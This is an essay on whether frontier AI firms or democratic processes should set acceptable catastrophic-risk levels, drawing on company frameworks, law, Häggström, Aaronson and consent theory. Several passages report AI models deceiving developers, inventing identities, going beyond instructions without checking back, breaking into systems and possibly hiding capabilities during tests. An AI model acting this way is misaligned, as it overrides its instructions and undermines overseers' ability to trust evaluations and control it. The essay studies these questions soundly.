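# Who should decide about AI risk: a few technology firms or democratic processes? The comparison with climate change

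## Who decides today how much AI risk to take?

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and other data. They can answer questions, write software, do research and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies that train the most capable of these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers.

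The people who run these companies expect great benefits from AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI could help cure most cancers and prevent Alzheimer's disease, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Austin (2026) points out in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the firms themselves also warn that continued rapid development carries some chance of human extinction. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes deaths, or a loss of human control, on the scale of a civilisation, up to extinction.

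Anyone who keeps building such systems has therefore chosen, openly or not, an acceptable risk level, which is the highest probability of catastrophe that a decision-maker will tolerate for the sake of the benefits. Nearly everyone alive would bear the consequences of a wrong choice, but hardly any of them take part in the decision. A democratic process would include them, because it gives the people bound by a decision an equal say in it, either directly or through representatives they can remove.

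It is easier to see who holds this authority after splitting it up. Building a frontier model involves at least five decisions about risk:

- whether to train a model more capable than the existing ones
- what tests the model must pass
- whether to release it
- when to halt its training or use
- what probability of catastrophe is tolerable

The other decisions all depend on what probability of harm is tolerable, because a test is strict or lax only relative to a view of how much danger is too much.

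### Company frameworks and boards

Companies set most of the rules for these decisions in documents they write themselves. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described what such a document should contain. A developer would assess the risks of its models, set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each threshold, and be ready to pause if the safeguards were missing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google's Frontier Safety Framework are documents of this general kind.

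OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows fairly clearly who decides inside one firm. It sets two thresholds for what a model can do, High and Critical. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards are necessary, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The thresholds do not state a probability of disaster, so the acceptable level of risk depends on how the company's own leaders interpret "sufficiently".

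OpenAI first applied this procedure to a Critical case in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached that threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI assessed the model, chose the stronger safeguards and released it. No law required the company to get an outside body's consent first.

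The board committee is, on paper, the strongest internal check. OpenAI consists of a nonprofit foundation and a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter names a social purpose besides profit. The OpenAI Foundation says its Safety and Security Committee governs safety practices at both. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that directors making safety decisions may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The group adds that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. Even if that power is as strong as it sounds, the public did not choose the committee's members and cannot remove them, and the members decide for themselves what a mission to benefit all of humanity requires.

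Rules about training came later than rules about release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, though OpenAI called this an aspiration. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release. These rules are meaningfully stricter, but OpenAI still both writes the safety case and decides whether it succeeds.

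### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A release decision from the same month probably shows the system at its best. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. It had also become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

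OpenAI scrapped the launch of Astra 6.1 on the eve of its annual developer conference because of its own test results. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives the company credit for this but argues that the decision should never have been OpenAI's. A firm gains from having the best model on the market, competitors might use the delay to get ahead, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also doubts that OpenAI has earned much trust, since it apparently waited weeks before telling Australian officials that its agents (models that act on computers by themselves) had accessed government medical data.

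The episode is evidence against the crudest charge, that a company will release anything it can sell. It is harder to say how far it supports trust in company judgment, because outsiders do not know what standard a model must meet before release. The earlier GPT-6 Astra met that standard, yet the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models did. In some cases, Jackson reports, it invented identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the finding harder to interpret. Still, the institute could do little more than publish its concern, and OpenAI could keep selling the model.

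### Halting, alone or together

Any company can stop its own work, and OpenAI has done so. After its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that new safeguards would guide the pace of development, and in September it paused training of its most advanced models.

A laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, so OpenAI has asked for shared rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman signed on November 30, calls for limits on how capable "superintelligence" becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. The proposal does not specify the first threshold or the evidence that would satisfy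 it, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes. Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares OpenAI's title, reads it as a fancy way of admitting that there are no limits. That is too harsh on a first draft, though a limit without a number does leave the decision with the developers.

The United States government also influences how much AI risk is taken, and it has not always pushed towards caution. Austin recounts that President Donald Trump threatened the frontier companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. In late September their leaders signed a voluntary, "morally binding" White House accord under which they may meet to set safety standards. The companies had complained that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, hindered such coordination. The morning after the signing,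 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, disclosed an investigation into several of the signatories. A joint halt therefore depends on whether the administration would tolerate it as well as on whether the companies want it.

Trump is an elected president, so this is not purely private power. Austin objects that no legislature chose the policy and that the meetings were held in private. Austin has the same objection to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up and funding to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. The companies are modelling it on the self-regulator of American stockbrokers, but without a federal agency to oversee it, as that body has.

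### What the law requires

In November 2025, CBS News reported that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety. Bills to require such tests were still pending in December 2026. The binding rules come from American states and the European Union.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

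The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, it has required companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the European Commission's powers to enforce this began a year later. The delays to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 concern "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring, not these duties. The Commission can ask a developer to add safeguards and, if necessary, withdraw a model from the European market, which is the closest that any public power now in force over frontier models comes to a power to halt them.

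These laws mainly require a company to have a method, disclose it and follow it. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes how OpenAI complies. The company defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident, a threshold far below the scale of a civilisational catastrophe. It commits to reviewing at least every six months whether its European reports on its most capable models need updating, and it brings in outside evaluators to test safeguards. But none of the three laws specifies what probability of such an event is acceptable. California's law leaves developers to set their own thresholds. Under the European code of practice, developers write down their own criteria for accepting a risk, which the Commission may then question.

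The laws also constrain training less than release. OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers externally deployed models but covers internal deployment only in some cases, where a model might circumvent oversight. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that other internal practices under its *Preparedness Framework* go beyond current legal requirements. Those practices are voluntary, and the company can change them. Critics observed that OpenAI had dropped manipulation from the framework's risk categories, according to Feedbagel's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*.

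OpenAI did not tell the police when it banned a user who had discussed gun violence with its chatbot. The user later killed eight people in Canada, and the company has since promised to report such cases more readily. In CIVICUS Lens' *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), Harvard researcher Caio Machado points out that OpenAI could change its reporting threshold again, that no independent body can review its individual decisions, and that the promise does not bind its competitors. A voluntary threshold for dangerous capabilities has the same weaknesses.

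Courts might shift some of this authority. In autumn 2026, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without guardrails approved by a third party, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things'*. Under such an order, OpenAI would no longer decide alone whether to train a new model.

### What the executives say about their own authority

Some of the people who hold this power say they should not. In an interview broadcast in November 2025, the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. He said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" and gave this as one reason for supporting regulation (Rogelberg, 2026, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*). Three months later, he said that power in the industry had become concentrated "almost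 overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

Some critics question the motives behind these statements. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of using alarming research to get rules that would shut out openly available models. Amodei denies that the company's caution is for show, but he has conceded that it works under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". Whatever the motive, his critics would hardly dispute the admission itself, but it does not change who decides. That will change only when someone else has the power to decide.

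In October 2026, Politico asked Altman how his outlook differed from Amodei's. He answered that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people's freedom to use it. He was speaking of hacks, scams and misuse, and he excluded "the really catastrophic risks", among them a serious loss of control to AI. He also argued for wide access to AI, and called the idea that a single laboratory should hold the technology and share out the gains "a completely unacceptable trade-off" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*).

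Still, Altman decides which bad things the world should accept and which it should not. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, objected that "a handful of tech oligarchs get to make that decision" for everybody else. In another interview that Sunil cites, Altman came closer to naming an acceptable risk level. He said a 10% chance that AI kills people by the end of the decade was too high, and insisted that OpenAI would not take such a risk. That still leaves a wide range of risks below 10%. With about eight billion people alive, even a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and no public body has ruled on whether that would be tolerable.

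### Two arguments, and the climate comparison

One argument is that this arrangement is wrong even if the companies decide well. A firm that trains a dangerous model risks the lives of people who never agreed to it, many of them in countries with no power over the firm. Everyone exposed to the risk should therefore decide how much to take, through institutions that hear evidence, weigh the interests of winners and losers, and revise the decision over the years. A conscientious chief executive does not solve the problem, because the public cannot keep that executive in office or dismiss a worse one.

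The opposing argument is that legislatures need months or years to act, and some dangers don't allow that. A health officer at the start of an outbreak may have to close a building before anyone can hold a vote. If AI moves faster than lawmakers can, and if what happens within a short period settles the outcome, the few people who understand and control the systems may have to act on behalf of everyone else. This argument justifies leaving the decision to a few people only when there is no time for a collective one. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether AI risk is urgent in this narrow sense.

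Climate policy is the usual comparison because climate change is also a danger to the whole planet that results from useful and profitable work. Emissions from one country warm all the others, and some of the damage is irreversible. The companies responsible know a good deal about the problem, but few people think oil companies should decide how much the planet warms. Governments have negotiated about it since the United Nations climate convention of 1992, and in Paris in 2015 they agreed to hold warming well below 2°C. AI has no comparable publicly negotiated limit. But global emissions rose through most of those decades, so people who doubt that democracies can act in time also cite climate change.

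## May a few people accept a deadly risk on everyone's behalf?

People may usually risk their own lives, but they should ask before risking someone else's. The moral case against letting companies set the acceptable level of risk applies this ordinary rule to AI. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025), gives one of the clearest versions of this argument, starting with an example about a taxi.

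### The taxi and the bridge

A passenger is riding with two close relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, but it carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. The passenger says no, as nearly anyone would.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release OpenAI's model GPT-5. The release would give many millions of people a useful product, but with some risk that the AI would take control from humans and perhaps kill them all. That fear rests on three claims: machines can become far better than people at whatever it takes to gain power, they may do so fairly soon, and they may pursue goals harmful to people unless developers find a way to prevent it. Häggström concedes that the timing is open to reasonable debate. Someone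 who rejects the claims altogether will not see the release as a gamble.

He notes three differences between the cases:

- The passenger knows the probability of a crash, but nobody has a reliable estimate for an AI release.
- The AI release could do far more good than saving five minutes, and far more harm than killing four people.
- The driver asks permission, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people at risk.

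Häggström thinks all three give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. The lack of permission clearly does, but the other two are less clear-cut. An unknown probability might be above or below 1%, so it counts against the release only if the person imposing a risk has to show that it is small. Häggström puts that burden on the developers, and it seems fair to put it on anyone who endangers strangers.

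AI's larger stakes are a bigger problem for his comparison. Jumping the bridge would save the four people twenty minutes between them. If each has forty years left to live, the expected loss is more than a year and a half of life, so the jump is clearly not worth it. AI might cure diseases that kill millions, which makes its gamble much less lopsided. The taxi example is better at showing why permission matters. Even if the driver had an excellent reason to hurry, the passengers should have a say in whether to jump.

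OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no catastrophe followed. This is weak evidence that the release was safe, because a driver who takes a 1% risk of crashing also arrives safely 99 times out of 100.

Häggström doubts that a company could meet the burden of proof by testing its models first. Testers can't try every situation that a model will meet in use. A sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do, so the results are trustworthy only if the testers already know that the model isn't deceiving them. The testers also have to work with the model before anyone has established that it is safe. He calls such testing "strictly speaking, useless", which goes too far, because tests can reveal a danger even though they are much worse at establishing that there is none. Jackson recounts that OpenAI scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra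 in September 2026 because of its own test results.

### The Trinity test

The closest precedent for risking everyone's lives comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing more heat and possibly igniting the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Nautilus recounts that the two men drove to a lake to talk in secret. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theorists, calculated that ignition was extremely unlikely, and in July 1945 the project detonated its first bomb in the Trinity test.

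Häggström stresses how much doubt remained, and quotes a report by Teller and two colleagues that ends by calling further work on the problem "highly desirable". But Teller's group wrote that report the year after the test, according to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, so its last sentence can't show what the physicists thought beforehand. Its main finding, that the heated air would always lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, was also reassuring. However, nobody measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse until a laboratory at Oak Ridge did so in the 1950s, and Wiescher and Langanke conclude that in 1945 the physicists could not call ignition impossible.

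Bethe remembered no such doubt. In a 1991 interview included in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said the matter was completely clear before the test. Compton, who had not seen Bethe's calculations, stayed worried for longer.

Trinity therefore shows how few people can end up deciding, though it is a doubtful example of people knowingly taking a large gamble. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. Bethe later said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. If Buck was right, one official chose an acceptable level of risk for all of humanity without their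 knowledge. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, his limit would have allowed roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

The physicists had a theory they could use for their calculations, but AI developers have nothing comparable. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report said the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that further research was needed. Häggström finds the wording eerily similar to that of the atomic report.

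### The Faust parameter

In his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. This is more than 6,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton.

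Many readers took Aaronson's 2% for a forecast. His follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, explains that it was only the risk he would tolerate. His forecast happened to be the same, about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

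A 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. Even one chance in a million means 8,000, which Häggström describes as "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He doesn't treat such sums as decisive, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can lead to absurd advice, such as never crossing a street in case it sets off a chain of events that ends in a world war. This is less of a problem for risks of a few per cent, which people weigh all the time in medicine. His argument relies only on the danger to people now alive, although counting future generations would make the expected loss vastly larger.

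Expected deaths also leave out some things that people reasonably care about. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of someone who might prefer a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies to a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die, just to avoid large disasters. The preferred option has twice as many expected deaths, but the preference isn't foolish. Someone who feels this way about everyone dying at once will set the limit on that risk well below what expected deaths alone would suggest.

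Häggström declines to name his own Faust parameter, saying only that it lies far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. His more useful point is that a limit applied to each model separately lets the total risk accumulate. Suppose Altman considers a 2% risk acceptable for GPT-5. The same reasoning would then permit another 2% for GPT-6, for GPT-7, and for each new model from Anthropic, Google or the Chinese company DeepSeek. If every release uses the full allowance, the chance of surviving *n* of them is 0.98ⁿ.

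| Releases, each with a 2% risk | Chance that humanity survives them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 34 | 50.3% |
| 35 | 49.3% |
| 100 | 13% |

Extinction becomes more likely than survival at the 35th release. Four companies each releasing three models a year would reach that release in just under three years.

The calculation assumes only that each release carries a 2% risk given everything people have learned from the earlier ones. Critics might object that the risks of different releases aren't independent, since a model similar to a harmless one is probably harmless too. That is true, but the calculation doesn't require independence. A better objection is that most releases may come nowhere near the limit. The table shows what a limit of 2% per release would permit and doesn't predict the actual risk.

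The remedy is to limit the total risk across all releases. To keep the combined risk of 35 equally dangerous releases at 2%, each could carry only about 0.06%, or roughly 1 in 1,700. If releases go on indefinitely, any fixed risk per release, however small, will push the chance of survival towards zero. The risk of each new model would therefore have to shrink quickly enough for the sum of all the risks to stay under the limit. Aaronson's original bargain also set a total, because he accepted a single risk in exchange for all the answers. The arithmetic is therefore an objection to reusing his figure for every product, but not to the figure itself.

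OpenAI can't keep humanity's combined risk below 2% by monitoring only its own models, because its rivals add to the same total. Somebody has to track the risk across all the companies and be able to refuse the next release once the total reaches the limit. So even people who would accept Aaronson's 2% and trust every chief executive involved have a reason to want a decision-maker above the individual companies.

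### If everyone must consent

Aaronson chose a number for himself, and other people would choose different ones. The taxi story suggests the obvious solution of asking everyone. Medicine does roughly this. Doctors must get a patient's informed consent before treatment, and the Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, calls the voluntary consent of research subjects "absolutely essential", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts.

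A patient who refuses an operation stops only that operation, but if a shared risk required everyone's consent, one person's refusal would stop the whole project for everyone. Hansson applies this to driving. Any car slightly raises the chance that somebody in town will die, so a single resident could ban cars by refusing to accept that increase. People would go on blocking one another until they had created what he calls a "society of stalemates". This rule would block almost every large technology, including many that have saved lives.

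Häggström accepts the objection. He also accepts Hansson's other point, that a procedure people cannot opt out of should not be called informed consent. It follows that nobody, whether a company or a parliament, can obtain informed consent in the medical sense for frontier AI.

This doesn't make the risk permissible. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson proposes that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that good enough reasons can override it. The hard part is saying which reasons are good enough. The philosopher Robert Nozick observed that a fixed threshold of probability looks arbitrary, since we don't think stealing becomes acceptable when the sum is only a penny. Hansson suggests instead that a risk is acceptable if it belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person who bears it. For example, I may expose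 you to the small danger of my driving because you may expose me to yours, and we both gain from living in a society with cars.

Frontier AI would not easily pass this test. A farmer in Malawi who bears part of the extinction risk from OpenAI's models cannot impose a comparable risk on OpenAI in return. In exchange, the farmer would have to receive benefits, such as cheap medicines or a higher income, and someone would have to make sure that this happened. If the models did cause human extinction, nobody would be left to compensate.

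### From individual consent to a vote

Häggström asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent" in place of individual consent. He thinks this would be needed even without a risk of extinction, because he expects the companies' plans, if they succeed, to upend the labour market and transform every part of society, and he thinks it unjust to do that to people who have not agreed to it. Genuine agreement would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. When he wrote in 2025, he saw neither condition being met.

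He moves from individual to collective consent in only a few sentences, and the step needs more defence. If the whole world voted and 60% of people accepted a 1% chance of extinction, the other 40% would face that risk against their will, just as they do now. By Hansson's standard they would not have consented, even if we called the result "collective consent".

Voting is easier to defend as a fair way to settle a disagreement than as a form of consent. People disagree about how much risk to take, but they must all live with the same decision, so any procedure will leave some people with a decision they didn't consent to. A vote gives those people's views the same weight as everyone else's. When a chief executive decides, the decision is imposed on nearly everyone, including those who like it. A vote also gives equal weight to people who want AI's benefits sooner, who would suffer too if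 a minority of objectors could block everything.

One usual reason to accept losing a vote is that the result can be reversed later, but this reason is weaker when the risk is extinction. A party that loses an election can try again in a few years, and voters can repeal a bad law, but nobody can undo the release of an AI that kills everyone. Waiting leaves the choice open, although people who die in the meantime lose out. This seems a good reason to require more than a bare majority before taking a large irreversible risk, as many constitutions do for amendments, but it isn't a reason to let a group smaller than a majority decide.

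Most proposals for public control concern the conditions under which companies may build advanced AI. In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal say they think the public should first decide whether to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. They define AGI as a system that can do any mental task at least as well as a typical person. They want this democratic "greenlight" in addition to safety rules, and they cite human cloning as a technology whose development societies chose to stop or slow.

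Lazar and Pascal also apply their argument to companies' attempts to consult the public. A company that invites comments still controls the agenda and chooses where comments are welcome. Once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into the company, Lazar and Pascal expect the investors' money to determine that agenda, whatever the company's charter says. They would rather have a well-funded public programme of AI research alongside the private ones, so that voters have a real alternative to the companies' plans.

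Reducing the extinction risk to zero would not satisfy them. They argue that if AGI governs better than people do, officials will be tempted to let it carry out rules, then write them, and finally choose a society's priorities. People could lose self-government through a series of steps that each seem sensible, without any rebellion by the machines. Setting an acceptable level of catastrophic risk would not address this worry, because it is not about death. The worry also applies to their own remedy, since a democracy that votes for AGI might give up its power to make later decisions.

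### Which public should vote?

An American election could give Häggström's democratic approval only on behalf of Americans, who make up about 4% of the people at risk. That would not satisfy the modern all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. An early version appears in the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian, which contains the maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) recounts this history and opens with the example of a fictional Texan billionaire who sets out to cool the planet on his own.

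The political scientist Robert Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle for deciding who belongs in a democracy, but its consequences troubled him. A friend in Latin America had half-jokingly claimed a right to vote in American elections because their results mattered so much there. Robert Goodin defended a similar idea in earnest in his 2007 paper *Enfranchising All-Affected Interests*. On Fung and Gray's account, he would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that could *possibly* affect them. The word "possibly" avoids a circular definition. Whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, which depends on who votes, so nobody could draw up the list of voters by waiting to see who was affected.

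*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, agrees that Goodin's reading of the principle is the only coherent one but finds it self-defeating. The principle was supposed to show where the boundaries of a democracy should lie, but if almost every decision might affect almost everyone, it draws no boundaries. The critique also questions why people with unequal stakes should have equal votes. Both are serious difficulties for decisions about school budgets or zoning. They matter much less for human extinction, which would certainly affect everyone and in which each person would lose the same thing, their life, so AI risk may be the case that suits the principle best.

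No worldwide electorate exists, and hardly anyone proposes creating one for AI. Goodin has since described a more modest arrangement in a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024). He argues that it made sense to define electorates by territory when living close together was a good sign that people's actions affected one another. Now that people can seriously harm one another from far away, outsiders could vote on the particular kinds of law that affect them, much as federal systems divide authority by subject. Fung and Gray also mention weaker forms of influence, such as a right to speak or a duty on decision-makers to examine how their choices affect outsiders. Even the weakest of these would give most of the world more influence over AI than it has now.

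### Cars, chatbots and the cost of waiting

Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power, cars, radio and the Internet, which all caused upheaval and which nobody voted on beforehand. He adds that restricting a technology is dangerous in itself because it requires government force, and cites the war on drugs as an example.

This is a persuasive defence of ordinary AI products. Requiring a referendum on every new chatbot would lead to something close to Hansson's stalemate. But societies could allow cars first and add speed limits and driving tests later because the early accidents killed few people and left everyone else able to respond. A catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently takes away human control would leave no chance to regulate afterwards. The case for prior approval is therefore strongest for the few models that might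 plausibly cause such a catastrophe, and much weaker for everything else.

Another reply, that people have already agreed to the risk by using AI products, is weak because agreeing to use a program isn't agreeing to the risks its successors might bring. A hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT when Aaronson wrote, but few of them could have known what those risks were. Some people use AI because an employer or competitor leaves them little choice. More importantly, extinction risk is an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than those who choose to create it. People who have never used a chatbot are in as much danger as those who use one every day, and users can't make themselves safer by cancelling a subscription.

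Altman seems to have seen this difficulty. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* recalls that he once talked about letting people elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why the people who were involved got to decide what happened to him.

The strongest moral reply is that waiting also kills people. If AI could cure major diseases, then every year of delay would mean the deaths of patients it would have saved, and they haven't consented to the delay any more than others have consented to the risk. Aaronson believes that opponents of nuclear power made a similar mistake in the 1970s and 1980s. They were sure they were protecting the world, but they made reactors so expensive that the world depended more on fossil fuels, which helped cause today's climate crisis. He also puts the chance of an existential catastrophe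 this century well above 2% even without AI, so waiting would not make the world safe.

A rough calculation helps show when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose that a year's delay leads to 10 million deaths, about the number cancer causes each year. Among eight billion people, lowering the risk of extinction by one eighth of a percentage point would save the same number of lives in expectation. If developers could use the year to lower the risk from 2% to 1%, the delay would save eight times as many expected lives as were lost. If they learned nothing during the year, or if a less careful rival used it to catch up, the 10 million deaths would bring no benefit.

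Much therefore depends on what a delay would achieve, and experts know more about that than most voters. But even if the experts settled that question, people would disagree about how much risk to accept. A patient who expects to die within the year may reasonably accept a much higher risk of extinction than the parent of a newborn would, and knowing how to train a model doesn't qualify anyone to decide between them.

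## Would a few firms take more risk than the public would choose?

Even if a company has no right to take risks on everyone's behalf, it might choose the same level of risk as the public would. That depends on what the company stands to gain and lose, what its rivals do, and how often it misjudges the danger.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a new AI model brings a gain *G* if all goes well and a loss *L* if it causes a disaster, which happens with probability *p*. On average, releasing the model is worthwhile if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*. The two sides are equal when

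*p* = *G* / (*G* + *L*)

This is the break-even probability. If society gains 1 from success and loses 50 from disaster, it breaks even at 1/51, or about 2%.

Now suppose the firm collects 10% of the gain and bears 0.1% of the loss. It stands to gain 0.1 or lose 0.05, so it breaks even at a risk of 0.1/0.15, or about 67%. At any risk between 2% and 67%, the release benefits the firm on average but leaves society worse off. This happens even if the firm isn't reckless or wrong about the odds, as long as it ignores the externality, here the 99.9% of the loss that falls on other people.

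The gap arises because the firm's share of the gain is 100 times its share of the loss. A firm with 10% of both would break even at 2%, as society does. A firm that collected 10% of the gain but paid for the whole loss would break even at only 0.2%, so it would hold back products that society would want. Making firms pay for all the harm they cause can therefore also lead to the wrong decision, unless they receive more of the benefit.

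Executives can reply that they live on the same planet as everyone else. Extinction would kill them and their families and end their profits. This is a good reply about extinction, because nobody can shift 99.9% of the loss from their own death onto other people. But executives may still gain much more from success than most people do. If an ordinary person gains 1 from AI and loses 50 by dying, that person breaks even at a 2% risk of extinction. An executive who gains 5, in wealth and a place in history, and also loses 50 by dying would break even at 5/55, or 9%. The gap between 2% and 9% matters, but it is far smaller than the gap between 2% and 67%.

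The split of gains and losses therefore matters most for disasters that the executives would survive, and many experts think such disasters are fairly likely. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. For 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more if companies and governments carried on as usual.

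| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are not estimates of extinction, since a single very destructive hurricane can cost more than $100 billion. They also can't be added together, because one disaster could fall under several headings. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, and some had volunteered for the study, so they may worry more than most. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. In an earlier tournament, forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%.

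The survey's findings about responsibility depend less on exact probabilities. On a five-point scale, the experts typically rated AI users and the affected public at 4 or 5 for vulnerability but only 2 or 3 for responsibility. They gave developers of general-purpose AI 4 or 5 for responsibility and 3 or 4 for vulnerability, since lawsuits and lost reputation can hurt a company too. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 for responsibility. Most of the harm would thus fall on people other than those best placed to prevent it, which Saeri and colleagues describe as a form of moral hazard. The same is true of aviation and medicines, but the law requires manufacturers in those industries to meet standards and pay for many of their failures.

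### If rivals will go ahead anyway

Competition gives a firm a reason to take risks even if its leaders expect that a catastrophe would kill them too. Suppose its rivals will release models that together carry a 10% risk of extinction, and its own release would raise the total to 11%. Staying out wouldn't remove the 10%, so the firm weighs its profits against only the one extra percentage point. A firm that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may even believe that taking business from them lowers the total risk. But every rival can reason the same way, and the 10% that one firm treats as fixed results from the other firms' decisions.

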